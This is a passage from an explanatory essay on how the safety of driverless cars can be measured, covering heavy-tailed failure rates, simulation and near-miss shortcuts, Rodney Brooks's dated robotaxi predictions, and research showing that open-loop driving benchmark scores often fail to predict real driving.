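A company can get some idea of which case it is in by checking whether failures repeat. If testers keep meeting the same few problems, the list is probably short. If nearly every failure is new after hundreds of millions of miles, testers have not yet seen most of the tail.

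The example depends on each repair fixing only one kind of surprise. A system that learned about fallen wires might also cope better with ropes, hoses and drooping branches. If each of the thousand repairs covered 50 related kinds, with no overlap, they would halve the failure rate. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his argument, Koopman accepts that generalising from observed events will help, but warns that the tail could still be too heavy for the drive-and-fix loop. How well the loop works therefore depends heavily on how far a typical repair generalises, and on whether it breaks something else.

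Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives reasons to doubt that repairs generalise well. Many rare situations are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding a similar pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A car could have seen thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still confuse the two situations.

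Retraining may also fail. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He expects that catching enough of the rare cases will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. In the meantime, he says, companies rely on remote assistants for common sense. This only works if the car detects that it needs help, and machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they weren't trained on.

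### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalled an early Waymo demonstration ride in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The car drove him around Palo Alto "in 2014 or something like that", and it drove perfectly, so he thought the product was very close. More than a decade after the ride, he told Patel that self-driving cars were still "nowhere near done".

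That evidence was weak. If the ride was ten miles long, by the RAND formula it supported 95 per cent confidence only that the car failed less often than about once every four miles.

Karpathy calls the rest of the work a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. Each nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures and, in his experience, takes the same amount of work. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

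This is an engineer's impression, and he offered no data for it. It is also more hopeful than it sounds, because if each nine takes the same amount of work, a team working at a steady pace improves exponentially. In the bad version of Koopman's example, the team works just as hard but barely improves.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a car has to improve from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per million. It must become a thousand times more reliable, which is three more nines, or about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024). If reliability doubles every year, this would take ten years. If it doubles every four months, it would take 40 months, or a little over three years. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla works out to a doubling every six to nine months, at which rate it would take five to seven and a half years.

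Two people could therefore watch the same faultless ride, agree on how good the car is today, and still predict launch dates almost seven years apart. The doubling time also may not stay constant, since the early doublings may come from fixing common faults and the later ones from fixing rare ones.

As cars get safer, testers also need more miles to show how safe they are. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 failure-free miles to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 miles, and 3 million to support a claim of one per million.

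### Substitutes for road miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and also needed other methods of assessing safety, such as simulation and accelerated testing. Researchers have since worked on many of these methods.

A few days after the report came out, Bishop (2016) suggested in a reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, that testers count crashes, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. On RAND's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, a tester could measure their crash rate within a few million miles and divide it by 174 to estimate their death rate.

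Betschinske and colleagues describe a more general version of this method from an international safety standard. It divides the rate of harm that society will accept by the chance that a given fault leads to that harm, which gives the acceptable rate of the fault. For example, a car might sometimes brake for no reason. If one such event in ten happens with another car close behind, one in ten of those ends in a collision, and one collision in a hundred causes a serious injury, then the acceptable rate of false braking is 10,000 times the acceptable rate of serious injury, and testers can count false braking quickly.

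The weakness is that the ratios may differ between human drivers and driverless cars. A driverless car might never tailgate but occasionally fail to see a pedestrian. It would have few crashes, but a larger share of them would be deadly. Average severity also takes a lot of data to estimate reliably. Nautilus gives an example of a long-tailed set of numbers whose average looks steady at about 1,000 after a million samples, until a single value of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000.

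Close calls are more common than crashes, so they offer another shortcut. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains a related technique, subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. For example, if a car has a close call every 10,000 miles and one in 1,000 of them becomes a crash, it will crash about once every 10 million miles. Testers can measure how often close calls happen fairly quickly, but it is much harder to establish what fraction become crashes. The method also misses crashes that no close calls precede. A car that cannot detect a certain kind of trailer may have no close calls with trailers before it hits one.

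Simulation has the most obvious appeal because a computer can run a billion miles without hurting anyone. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that the simulated miles must exercise everything that real miles would have exercised. They also describe the "pesticide paradox", in which engineers fix bugs until a program passes a set of tests, but the program is then free only of the bugs those tests can find. It is also easy to overestimate how varied the simulated scenarios are. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set in which only four scenarios were distinct, and another 48 differed from those four only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving.

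In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan simulated a town where traffic crashes 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 for real Michigan drivers. They then made the surrounding cars behave dangerously much more often, and corrected for this by giving each crash less weight the more they had exaggerated the danger. A short simulation can then estimate a crash rate that would otherwise take a very long drive to measure.

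They tested Autoware, a free driving program that many researchers use, over about 3,500 laps of the town. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found a fault that nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after hearing about it. Koopman wrote in 2018 slides that simulation tests only what people have thought of. The roundabout fault is a partial counterexample, though the simulator still had to contain roundabouts and pushy drivers.

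The crash rate itself needs more caution. The researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the test left out perception errors. They also tuned the simulator to real crash statistics, so the close match with real crash rates is less impressive than it looks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the tuning assumes a human error causes twice as many crashes if it happens twice as often. An earlier run of the method, in *TeraSim* (2025), put Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate, partly because it used a lower figure for human crashes.

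None of this overturns the poor result for Autoware, since a factor of 1,000 leaves plenty of room for error. But a company with a good car needs to show that it is, say, 30 per cent safer than human drivers, and the simulator's errors could easily be larger than that. Some researchers are trying to make simulated crashes more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that existing simulators often leave out drivers' last-second braking or swerving, and uses records of real crashes to add it.

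A company can combine all of these in a safety case, which Koopman (2023) describes as a transparent argument based on evidence. It might include tests of the brakes, simulation results, crash counts and the procedures for remote help. Because no single kind of evidence has to prove the car safe on its own, the company can make its case long before it reaches 275 million miles. But the standard for a safety case can also be stricter than RAND's. Koopman and Widen argue that a good average is not enough if the car drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. By their criteria, a car that cut total deaths but killed more pedestrians could be unacceptable.

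Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including near-miss statistics, simulation and the use of earlier evidence, and found that none could fully replace it. They describe their ratings as subjective, and their worked example is automatic emergency braking, which is much simpler than a driverless taxi. A driverless taxi would probably need at least as much road testing.

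A company with enough cars can drive the remaining miles quickly. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks the miles that would take 100 cars more than 12 years, and concluded that widespread deployment would be "the true test". But the public would then be sharing the road with 10,000 cars before anyone had measured their death rate.

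## 2017 to 2026: Brooks on performance and competence, and his dated predictions

Karpathy thought self-driving cars were close because one had driven him around Palo Alto perfectly. By RAND's arithmetic, a single ride is almost no evidence of how often a car fails. Brooks separately argues that passengers know from experience what else a person who drives well can usually do, and assume the car can do those things too, when it may not be able to.

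He made this point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), his answer to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. He expanded on it in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), dated 7 September 2017. MIT Technology Review published an edited version as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

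### From performance to competence

Suppose a visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions. If the stranger answers confidently and the directions make sense, the visitor will probably also trust her to explain how to pay on the bus. This is a reasonable inference about a person, because someone who knows the streets usually knows the buses too.

Brooks's example of the inference going wrong is a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. If someone describes the photograph correctly, people assume she also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. Image-labelling software in 2017 could produce the same description, but it could only label more pictures, not answer any of these questions. The description is the software's performance, while its competence is the range of things people can rely on it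 to do.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People infer someone's wider competence from one performance by using what they know about how human abilities go together.
2. This only works for systems whose abilities go together in much the same way.
3. The abilities of AI systems do not go together in that way.
4. Therefore, when a machine performs a task as well as a person, nobody should assume that it has the rest of that person's competence.

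Driving tests rely on the first premise. An examiner watches a teenager drive for perhaps half an hour, and the teenager may then drive for sixty years. The examiner doesn't check whether the teenager knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, because practically every teenager knows that, but a car could pass the same test without that knowledge.

The third premise is the most vulnerable to new evidence. Language models that accept pictures can now answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions, so his 2017 example no longer applies to the best systems. But the premise requires only that AI systems' strengths and weaknesses go together differently from a person's, which can be true even of systems that aren't narrow.

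Brooks gives a newer example in his 2026 scorecard. He first used ChatGPT while adapting a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, to Apple's M1. ChatGPT told him in detail which library functions to call. The names looked just like Apple's other names, but the functions did not exist. A human programmer who gave such specific advice would almost always have used the functions. Brooks adds that specialised coding assistants have made real progress since then, so this particular weakness may not last. The example still shows that a machine can be fluent without being accurate much more easily than a colleague can.

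### The delivery truck

In early November 2025, a big FedEx truck was parked facing uphill outside Brooks's house in San Francisco. The street is steep, and there is rarely room for two cars to pass. The driver was moving a nine-foot load at the back, and it stuck out past the truck's side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and was about to try to squeeze past on that side.

Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed up. It tried again within a minute, and he blocked it a second time and then a third. After a while the car turned partly uphill, paused for a few seconds and drove away. He infers that it had called for help and that a remote worker had pointed it in the right direction. He says any human driver would have realised that the truck was eventually going to leave uphill, and would have turned round.

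Brooks cannot know what the car had detected or whether it would have hit anyone, and he is guessing that a remote worker was involved. But the car tried three times to get past, which suggests that it did not understand what a delivery is. Most people would assume that anyone who can drive across San Francisco understands that.

However, the argument about competence also limits what Brooks can conclude from stories like this. If a human driver tried three times to squeeze past someone unloading a truck, we could reasonably think him dangerous everywhere, because people who drive that badly in one situation tend to drive badly in others. By Brooks's own argument, we can't assume the same of a machine. A Waymo could be hopeless around delivery trucks but excellent at stopping for red lights. Brooks (2025) says in his scorecard that Waymos handle four-way stops "pretty well" and that he mostly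 feels safe riding in them.

The same scorecard describes a ride in which a Waymo pulled in behind a stationary 18-wheeler with flashing lights and green cones around it, then waited a long time before going round. Brooks suspects it would have done better with orange cones. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of the scorecard, one commenter called his criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty" because they included trivial delays like this one. Brooks was using the delay to show that the car does not learn as people do, since a person who had learned about orange cones would not need separate lessons about green ones. The commenter's objection would be fair if he were using it to show that the car is unsafe.

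### Exponentials and old cars

Two of the other errors in the 2017 essay apply directly to forecasts about cars. Brooks calls one of them "exponentialism", the assumption that something that has improved by equal multiples will keep doing so. His example is the amount of iPod storage that $400 could buy, which rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. When he was raising money for his MIT laboratory, he used to show sponsors this trend and ask what people would do with all that memory in their pockets.

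If storage had kept doubling every year, a $400 iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost a lot more than $400. The trend stopped because people already had enough room for their music, apps, photos and videos.

Brooks thought people were making the same mistake about AI. In the MIT Technology Review version, he calls the success of deep learning "an isolated event" that took 30 years to arrive, and says no law determines how often such events happen. That now looks too dismissive, because large language models came out of the same line of research within a few years. But the warning still applies to Karpathy's march of nines, since nothing guarantees that the next nine will take the same amount of work as the last.

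The other error is to expect people to adopt new technology quickly. Brooks pointed out that many cars bought in 2017 would still be on the road in 2040. This limits how soon every car can be self-driving, even if a perfect one goes on sale tomorrow. It matters less for taxis, since a taxi company can serve a whole city without waiting for people to replace their own cars.

Electric cars are a useful comparison because nobody doubts that they work. At the start of 2018, Brooks predicted that they would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027, and some readers took offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he says that even his date was probably "wildly optimistic". Norway reached 89 per cent in 2024, largely because of its taxes on petrol cars, so how quickly a country adopts electric cars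 depends partly on its policy.

### The predictions about taxis

The electric-car forecast was one of many that Brooks (2018) published in *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018. He complained that pundits took no responsibility for being right or wrong, so he attached dates to his own forecasts and promised to check them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

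Five of the predictions are about driverless taxis, and the table lists scores for four of them. The scores depend on whether a car counts as driverless if a remote human sometimes advises it, so it lists both results.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What had happened by August 2026 | Score if remotely assisted cars count | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Cruise was carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2023 | Correct | Correct so far |
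| A service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 | Almost certainly correct | Almost certainly correct |
| A service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area | 2032 | Waymo offered something very close to this in San Francisco in 2024 | Wrong by about eight years | Open |
| Services on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Neither place was in Waymo's ten cities | Open | Open |

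Brooks's first prediction was a fairly close call. By his account, Waymo had a service with no driver in the car in 2019, but only in one Arizona suburb. The prediction was right on its natural reading, though someone who counted that suburb as part of a major city would mark it wrong.

Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct in July 2026, about 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and he couldn't see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027. If Waymo kept doubling every year, it would have only 20 cities at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2028, and it would not pass 50 until 2029.

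SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks calculates this as growth of 38 per cent a year, a slower but still impressive rate, and writes that he did not foresee it. If the number of Waymo's cities grew at that rate from ten, it would reach 50 at the end of 2031.

Brooks's fifth taxi prediction was that driverless services would not operate in ten major cities before 2025, which also looks right. Christiano had given a 60 per cent chance that they would operate in ten cities by July 2023, so Brooks was the better forecaster on that question.

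Brooks's prediction for Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village requires a service on every street, with an exception if those areas first banned parking and human drivers. Both areas get more snow than the cities Waymo has chosen. In January 2026, Brooks noted that Waymo had not said when it might start operating in cities that commonly get significant snow.

One critic in the *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* discussion objected that "no earlier than" predictions are too easy. A forecast that flying cars will be widespread no earlier than 2025 is correct whether they arrive in 2060 or never. Another commenter replied that Brooks was answering executives who promised specific, much earlier dates. That makes the 2021 prediction more impressive than it looks today, since several companies had promised driverless cars by 2020 or 2021. But the objection still holds, because someone who wrote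 "not before 2100" beside every item would have got most of them right without knowing anything about cars. A prediction tests Brooks's judgement only if the event could plausibly have happened before his date, and the 2032 prediction gave the industry 14 years to beat it.

### Whether advice from a distance counts as driving

In January 2024, Brooks's 2032 prediction looked likely to hold. Cruise had suspended its service, and the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered Cruise's taxis off the streets. Brooks wrote that a driverless taxi service had seemed to be getting close "until the dirty laundry came out". Cruise had admitted that humans intervened a few per cent of the time, so he concluded that its service was not driverless.

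A year later, Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he did not count the prediction as a miss, and introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened although the underlying achievement is not what people expected. He said that humans were still in the loop and that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it picked people up and dropped them off.

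Several commenters accused Brooks of changing the standard for self-driving. One argued that he could go on claiming to be right until Waymo disconnected every car from the internet. Brooks answers that the industry changed the standard. He says companies had promised cars that needed no human control, then delivered something less and kept the name "self-driving".

He is probably right about what many people expected, but the wording of his prediction gives him little support. The prediction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) is for a driverless taxi service that has arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points but may cover only a restricted area. It does not mention remote humans. Beside it, he comments that Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis can already do this, which suggests a comparison between the rides themselves. On that comparison, Waymo comes very close to fulfilling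 the prediction.

Brooks has a better defence in the word "arbitrary". He complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, his newest post, from August 2026, he says a Waymo dropped him somewhere else even though the app had promised to take him home and he had spent more than 20 minutes with customer support. That's an irritating failure that no competent taxi driver would make. But the original list contrasts arbitrary stops with dedicated ones that work like bus stops, and a stop half a block from the house is much closer to the first kind.

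Brooks's claim that remote help puts a service below Level 4 is weaker, because the Level 4 definition rules out only the need for a human to drive. Brooks himself says that remote advice is different from a driver taking back the wheel in real time.

The definition still excludes some kinds of help. One test is what the car does if nobody answers its request for help. If it waits somewhere safe, the passengers are only delayed. If it would drive into danger without advice, the helper was doing part of the driver's job, whatever the company calls it. A car that stops in the middle of a junction is somewhere between these cases. In the FedEx incident, the danger arose while the car was acting on its own, and remote help then got it out of the way, if Brooks's guess is right. The incident is a reason to doubt the car's decisions, but it doesn't show that a remote human was keeping it safe.

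Brooks counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. One takes calls from passengers. Another gives the cars commands, such as to turn left instead of right, or to go without a green light when the power is out. The third consists of gig workers who do tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger has left open. All three cost money, and a human taxi driver would do most of this work alone, but only the second group's work has much to do with driving.

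For contrast, he describes his company Robust AI's warehouse robots, which have no remote operators. "They just work," he writes. Anyone in the warehouse can grab one of these robots and redirect it. Brooks would say, reasonably, that workers do this because they want to, whereas a Waymo signals for help because it needs it. But redirecting a robot doesn't show that it cannot move by itself.

Brooks's other rulings make his ruling on the 2032 prediction harder to defend. When he scored the 50-city prediction in July 2026, he decided that remotely assisted taxis could count because the world had changed since he made that prediction. By the same rule, he would have missed the 2032 prediction by about eight years.

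In another case, Brooks read his own prediction generously and counted it as correct. He had predicted that a new "big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he says large language models fulfilled this. But he also writes that these models use the same sort of networks with many more layers, and a commenter objected that they are just deep learning on a larger scale.

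## 2018 to 2026: whether scores on driving tests predict driving

Brooks argues mostly from single incidents, such as the Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck. Researchers can check his point more systematically by training dozens of driving models, scoring each one on a benchmark, having each one drive, and seeing whether the models with the best scores drive best. If they don't, a record score on a driving benchmark is weak evidence about driving, and a win at Go is presumably even weaker evidence.

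### Two ways to test a driving model

An open-loop test uses recordings of a human driving. The tester gives the model the camera images and the car's speed from one moment in a recording, and the model returns a plan for the next few seconds. The tester measures how far this plan is from the path the human took, then moves on to another moment. A plan that would have put the car in a ditch doesn't change the model's next input, because that also comes from the human's drive, with the car safely in its lane.

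In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, which is usually simulated. The model receives images and chooses an action, and the car carries out that action for perhaps a tenth of a second. The simulator then works out where everything has moved and produces the next images from there. If the car has drifted half a metre towards the kerb, the model has to choose its next action from that position.

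Open-loop tests are popular because they are fast and use real roads. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that closed-loop tests can take hours per model and that the same model can score differently on each run. Simulated streets also look and behave differently from real ones.

### How small errors grow

Many driving models learn by imitation, copying what an expert driver did in each recorded situation. Expert drivers rarely drift to the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Once the model lets the car drift, it has hardly any training for this and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the situations in the recordings.

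Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose that a drive consists of T decisions, that each bad step costs at most 1, and that the model differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then:

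J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The T is squared because a longer drive gives the model more chances to make its first error and more time for things to go wrong afterwards.

For example, suppose a model makes ten decisions a second, errs once in 10,000 decisions, and never gets back on course after an error. A ten-second drive has 100 decisions, so the model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and the expected number of bad steps is about 0.5. A 100-second drive has 1,000 decisions, and the expected number of bad steps is about 48, almost 100 times as many for a drive ten times as long. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the same reasoning to explain the bound.

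If the model instead recovered immediately after each error, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.01 for the short drive and 0.1 for the long one. An open-loop test would give both models the same error rate of one in 10,000, even though the model that doesn't recover would be expected to take almost 500 times as many bad steps on the long drive.

The bound describes the worst case, and many real models do better. Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which researchers let the model drive, record the situations it gets into, ask the expert what to do in each, and retrain on the old and new data together. The extra error then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the drive, as long as an expert could recover easily from any single mistake. That condition holds for a car that has drifted out of its lane, but not for one that has pulled out in front of a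 truck.

### Forty-five models in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well open-loop error predicts driving. They trained 45 models in CARLA, a driving simulator, on between 12 minutes and 80 hours of driving by an automated expert. The models also differed in size and training method. The models only had to steer, because the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. Each model then attempted 25 trips in traffic, in a town and weather absent from its training data.

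The usual open-loop measure was the average squared steering error on images from a forward-facing camera. The strength of its correlation with the share of trips completed was 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Steering error therefore accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in trip completion.

Codevilla and colleagues got better predictions by changing the test data. When they included drives in which they had deliberately disturbed the expert's steering, the correlation rose to 0.54. When they added two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, it rose to 0.77. A side camera records roughly what the front camera would record if the car were pointing the wrong way, so the added images cover some of the situations a drifting car gets into. The theory of compounding errors would predict this improvement.

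Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large but brief error during a turn barely changes an average over hours of driving, but it is enough to cause a crash.

The researchers calculated these correlations after discarding the half of the models with the worse open-loop scores. Narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation, so steering error is probably better at telling terrible models from decent ones than 0.39 suggests. But researchers mostly want to choose among decent models. In 12 such comparisons, the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver six times, while the model whose steering was least often off by at least 10 per cent was the best driver ten times.

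### Models that scored well without cameras

In 2023, many researchers compared their models on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose only input was 21 numbers. These encoded the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The model received no camera images or laser readings.

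Over three seconds, its plans were on average 0.29 metres from the human's path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two leading models that used cameras. VAD had slightly fewer collisions, at 0.14 per cent of plans against 0.19 per cent, but the difference was only two or three plans out of 4,819.

A car that drove like this on a real street would hit the first thing in its way, and Zhai and colleagues call their own model "an impractical toy". The model scored well because the car in nuScenes is usually going straight. If it is travelling at 30 miles an hour, the best guess is that it will be 40 metres further on in three seconds. The command also contained part of the answer, because researchers derived it from the recording. If the human's car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds, the command was "turn left".

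The model had learned a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the test data but would fail on the task the test is meant to measure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed that models with cameras were using much the same shortcut. They found that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data was straight driving, and that the plans of one model, VAD, depended mostly on the speed it was given and very little on the camera images. When they gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect any objects, but the average error of its plans rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and halved the speed that VAD received, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

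This also undermined comparisons between models. In the comparison where VAD seemed far more accurate than UniAD, only VAD received data on the car's own motion. When Li and colleagues gave both models this data, VAD's error was 0.37 metres and UniAD's was 0.46. Without it, UniAD was more accurate, with an error of 1.03 metres compared with 1.25 for VAD.

An average over mostly straight roads can also hide how a change to a model affects its driving in turns. When Li and colleagues trained their own simple model to recognise the map around it, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate on straight roads more than doubled, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. Only 13 per cent of the test scenes were turns, so the overall scores barely reflected this improvement.

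Li and colleagues proposed also measuring how often a plan crossed the edge of the road. The model without cameras did worse on this measure, with 2.93 per cent of its plans crossing the edge, against 1.59 per cent for the version of UniAD that used the car's own motion. But a model's score could also improve because its plans hardly moved. This happened when the researchers set VAD's speed input to zero, and its rate of crossing fell from 2.47 to 1.23 per cent.

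### The conflict in nuPlan

The nuScenes studies showed that a bad driver could get a good open-loop score. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that changes that improved the open-loop score often made the driving worse.

They used nuPlan, which is built from 1,300 hours of real driving and can run both kinds of test. It gives each planner the exact positions of the road and the traffic, so the results have nothing to do with how well a car sees. One planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than 20 years old that sets a car's acceleration:

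acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the car in front and s\* is the gap it should keep. The constant a limits the acceleration, and δ sets how gradually the car's acceleration falls as it approaches v₀. On an empty road, a slow car accelerates at nearly the full rate a. As the gap shrinks towards s\*, the last term approaches 1 and the car either stops accelerating or brakes.

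The table gives the scores out of 100. In these closed-loop tests, the other vehicles also follow the IDM formula and react to the car.

| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Follows the middle of a lane and uses the formula for speed | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | A small neural network that receives the middle of the lane and the car's own motion, but nothing about other traffic | 86 | 54 |
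| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Uses PDM-Closed for the first two seconds of each plan and adds learned corrections after that | 84 | 92 |
| Replay | Repeats exactly what the human driver did | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, although it had no information about other cars. In a closed-loop test, its small errors accumulated and it sometimes left the road. IDM did better in the closed-loop test than in the open-loop test. It might choose a different lane from the human driver, which is often safe but counts as a large error in an open-loop test. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's acceleration limit to a tenth of its original value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

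PDM-Hybrid, a driving planner, is the clearest case of a test score rising without any change in driving. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of any plan, so the researchers left those two seconds alone and trained a network to make the rest look more like a human's path. This doubled the planner's open-loop score, which measures how closely its plans match human driving, from 42 to 84. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which rewarded both open-loop scores and driving in simulation.

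Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. PDM-Closed picks its plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring formula, so it was partly built for the test. It also beat an exact replay of the human's drive by 92 to 80, but this doesn't show that it drives better than a person, because a replay can't adjust when the simulated traffic does something that the real traffic did not. When the other cars also repeated their recorded paths, the replay scored 94 and PDM-Closed scored 93.

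### Waymo's scaling study

The best evidence that open-loop scores can predict driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models with the same basic design on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. The models ranged from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Each model used five seconds of traffic data to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

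The forecasting error fell smoothly as the researchers used more computing power for training and increased the size of the model and the amount of data together. It roughly followed a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here L is the error, C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that no amount of computation would remove. Researchers had already found similar curves for language models.

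Baniodeh and colleagues then briefly trained the models further to follow a route, and let them drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the surrounding traffic repeated recorded movements, and the rest reacted to the car. The researchers adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, and counted a drive as a failure if the car crashed or if it covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. As computation rose, failures fell along a curve of the same shape, so within this family of models, those that forecast better also drove better.

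Waymo's result doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because they compared models that differed in many ways. One model might have a low error because it relied on the speedometer, and another because it had learned to interpret the road. Waymo's models had the same design, inputs and training objective, so a larger model had no obvious new way to lower its error without also driving better. The evidence that the relationship between error and driving breaks down across designs comes from studies like those of Codevilla and Dauner. Wang and colleagues write that Waymo's study showed this too, but it tested only one design.

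The study is limited as evidence about safety because all of the driving was simulated and the count of failures combined crashes with drives that were too slow or too fast. Crashes may therefore have fallen faster or slower than the total. The researchers also caution that they didn't test a wide enough range of computation to establish that failures follow a power law.

Even if failures do follow such a curve, that doesn't show that the last few of Karpathy's nines are close, because progress could be predictable and still take a great deal of computation. If b were −0.2, for example, halving the failures above the floor would take 32 times as much computation, and cutting them by nine-tenths would take 100,000 times as much. Each nine would then take 100,000 times as much computation as the one before, whereas Karpathy thought each took about the same amount of work. Engineers can also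 reduce failures by improving the data and the design.

### Newer tests

Researchers have responded to the failures of nuScenes and nuPlan with better tests. NAVSIM, from 2024, still uses recordings of real driving, but it doesn't score a plan by its distance from the human driver's path. According to *BLUE* (2026), the model makes one plan for the next four seconds, and a simulator moves the car along that plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The standard test set has about 12,000 samples.

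According to Wang and colleagues, the original version of NAVSIM combines five sub-scores, each between 0 and 1:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the road. TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time gap before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A plan that is perfect except for a progress score of 0.6 gets (5 + 2 + 3)/12, or 0.83. A plan that runs off the road scores zero, however good the rest of it is. A safe plan can now get full marks even if it uses a different lane from the human's. A second version adds sub-scores for things like obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane.

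NAVSIM is still essentially an open-loop test, because the model never has to respond to the results of its plan. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle carries on as it did in the recording.

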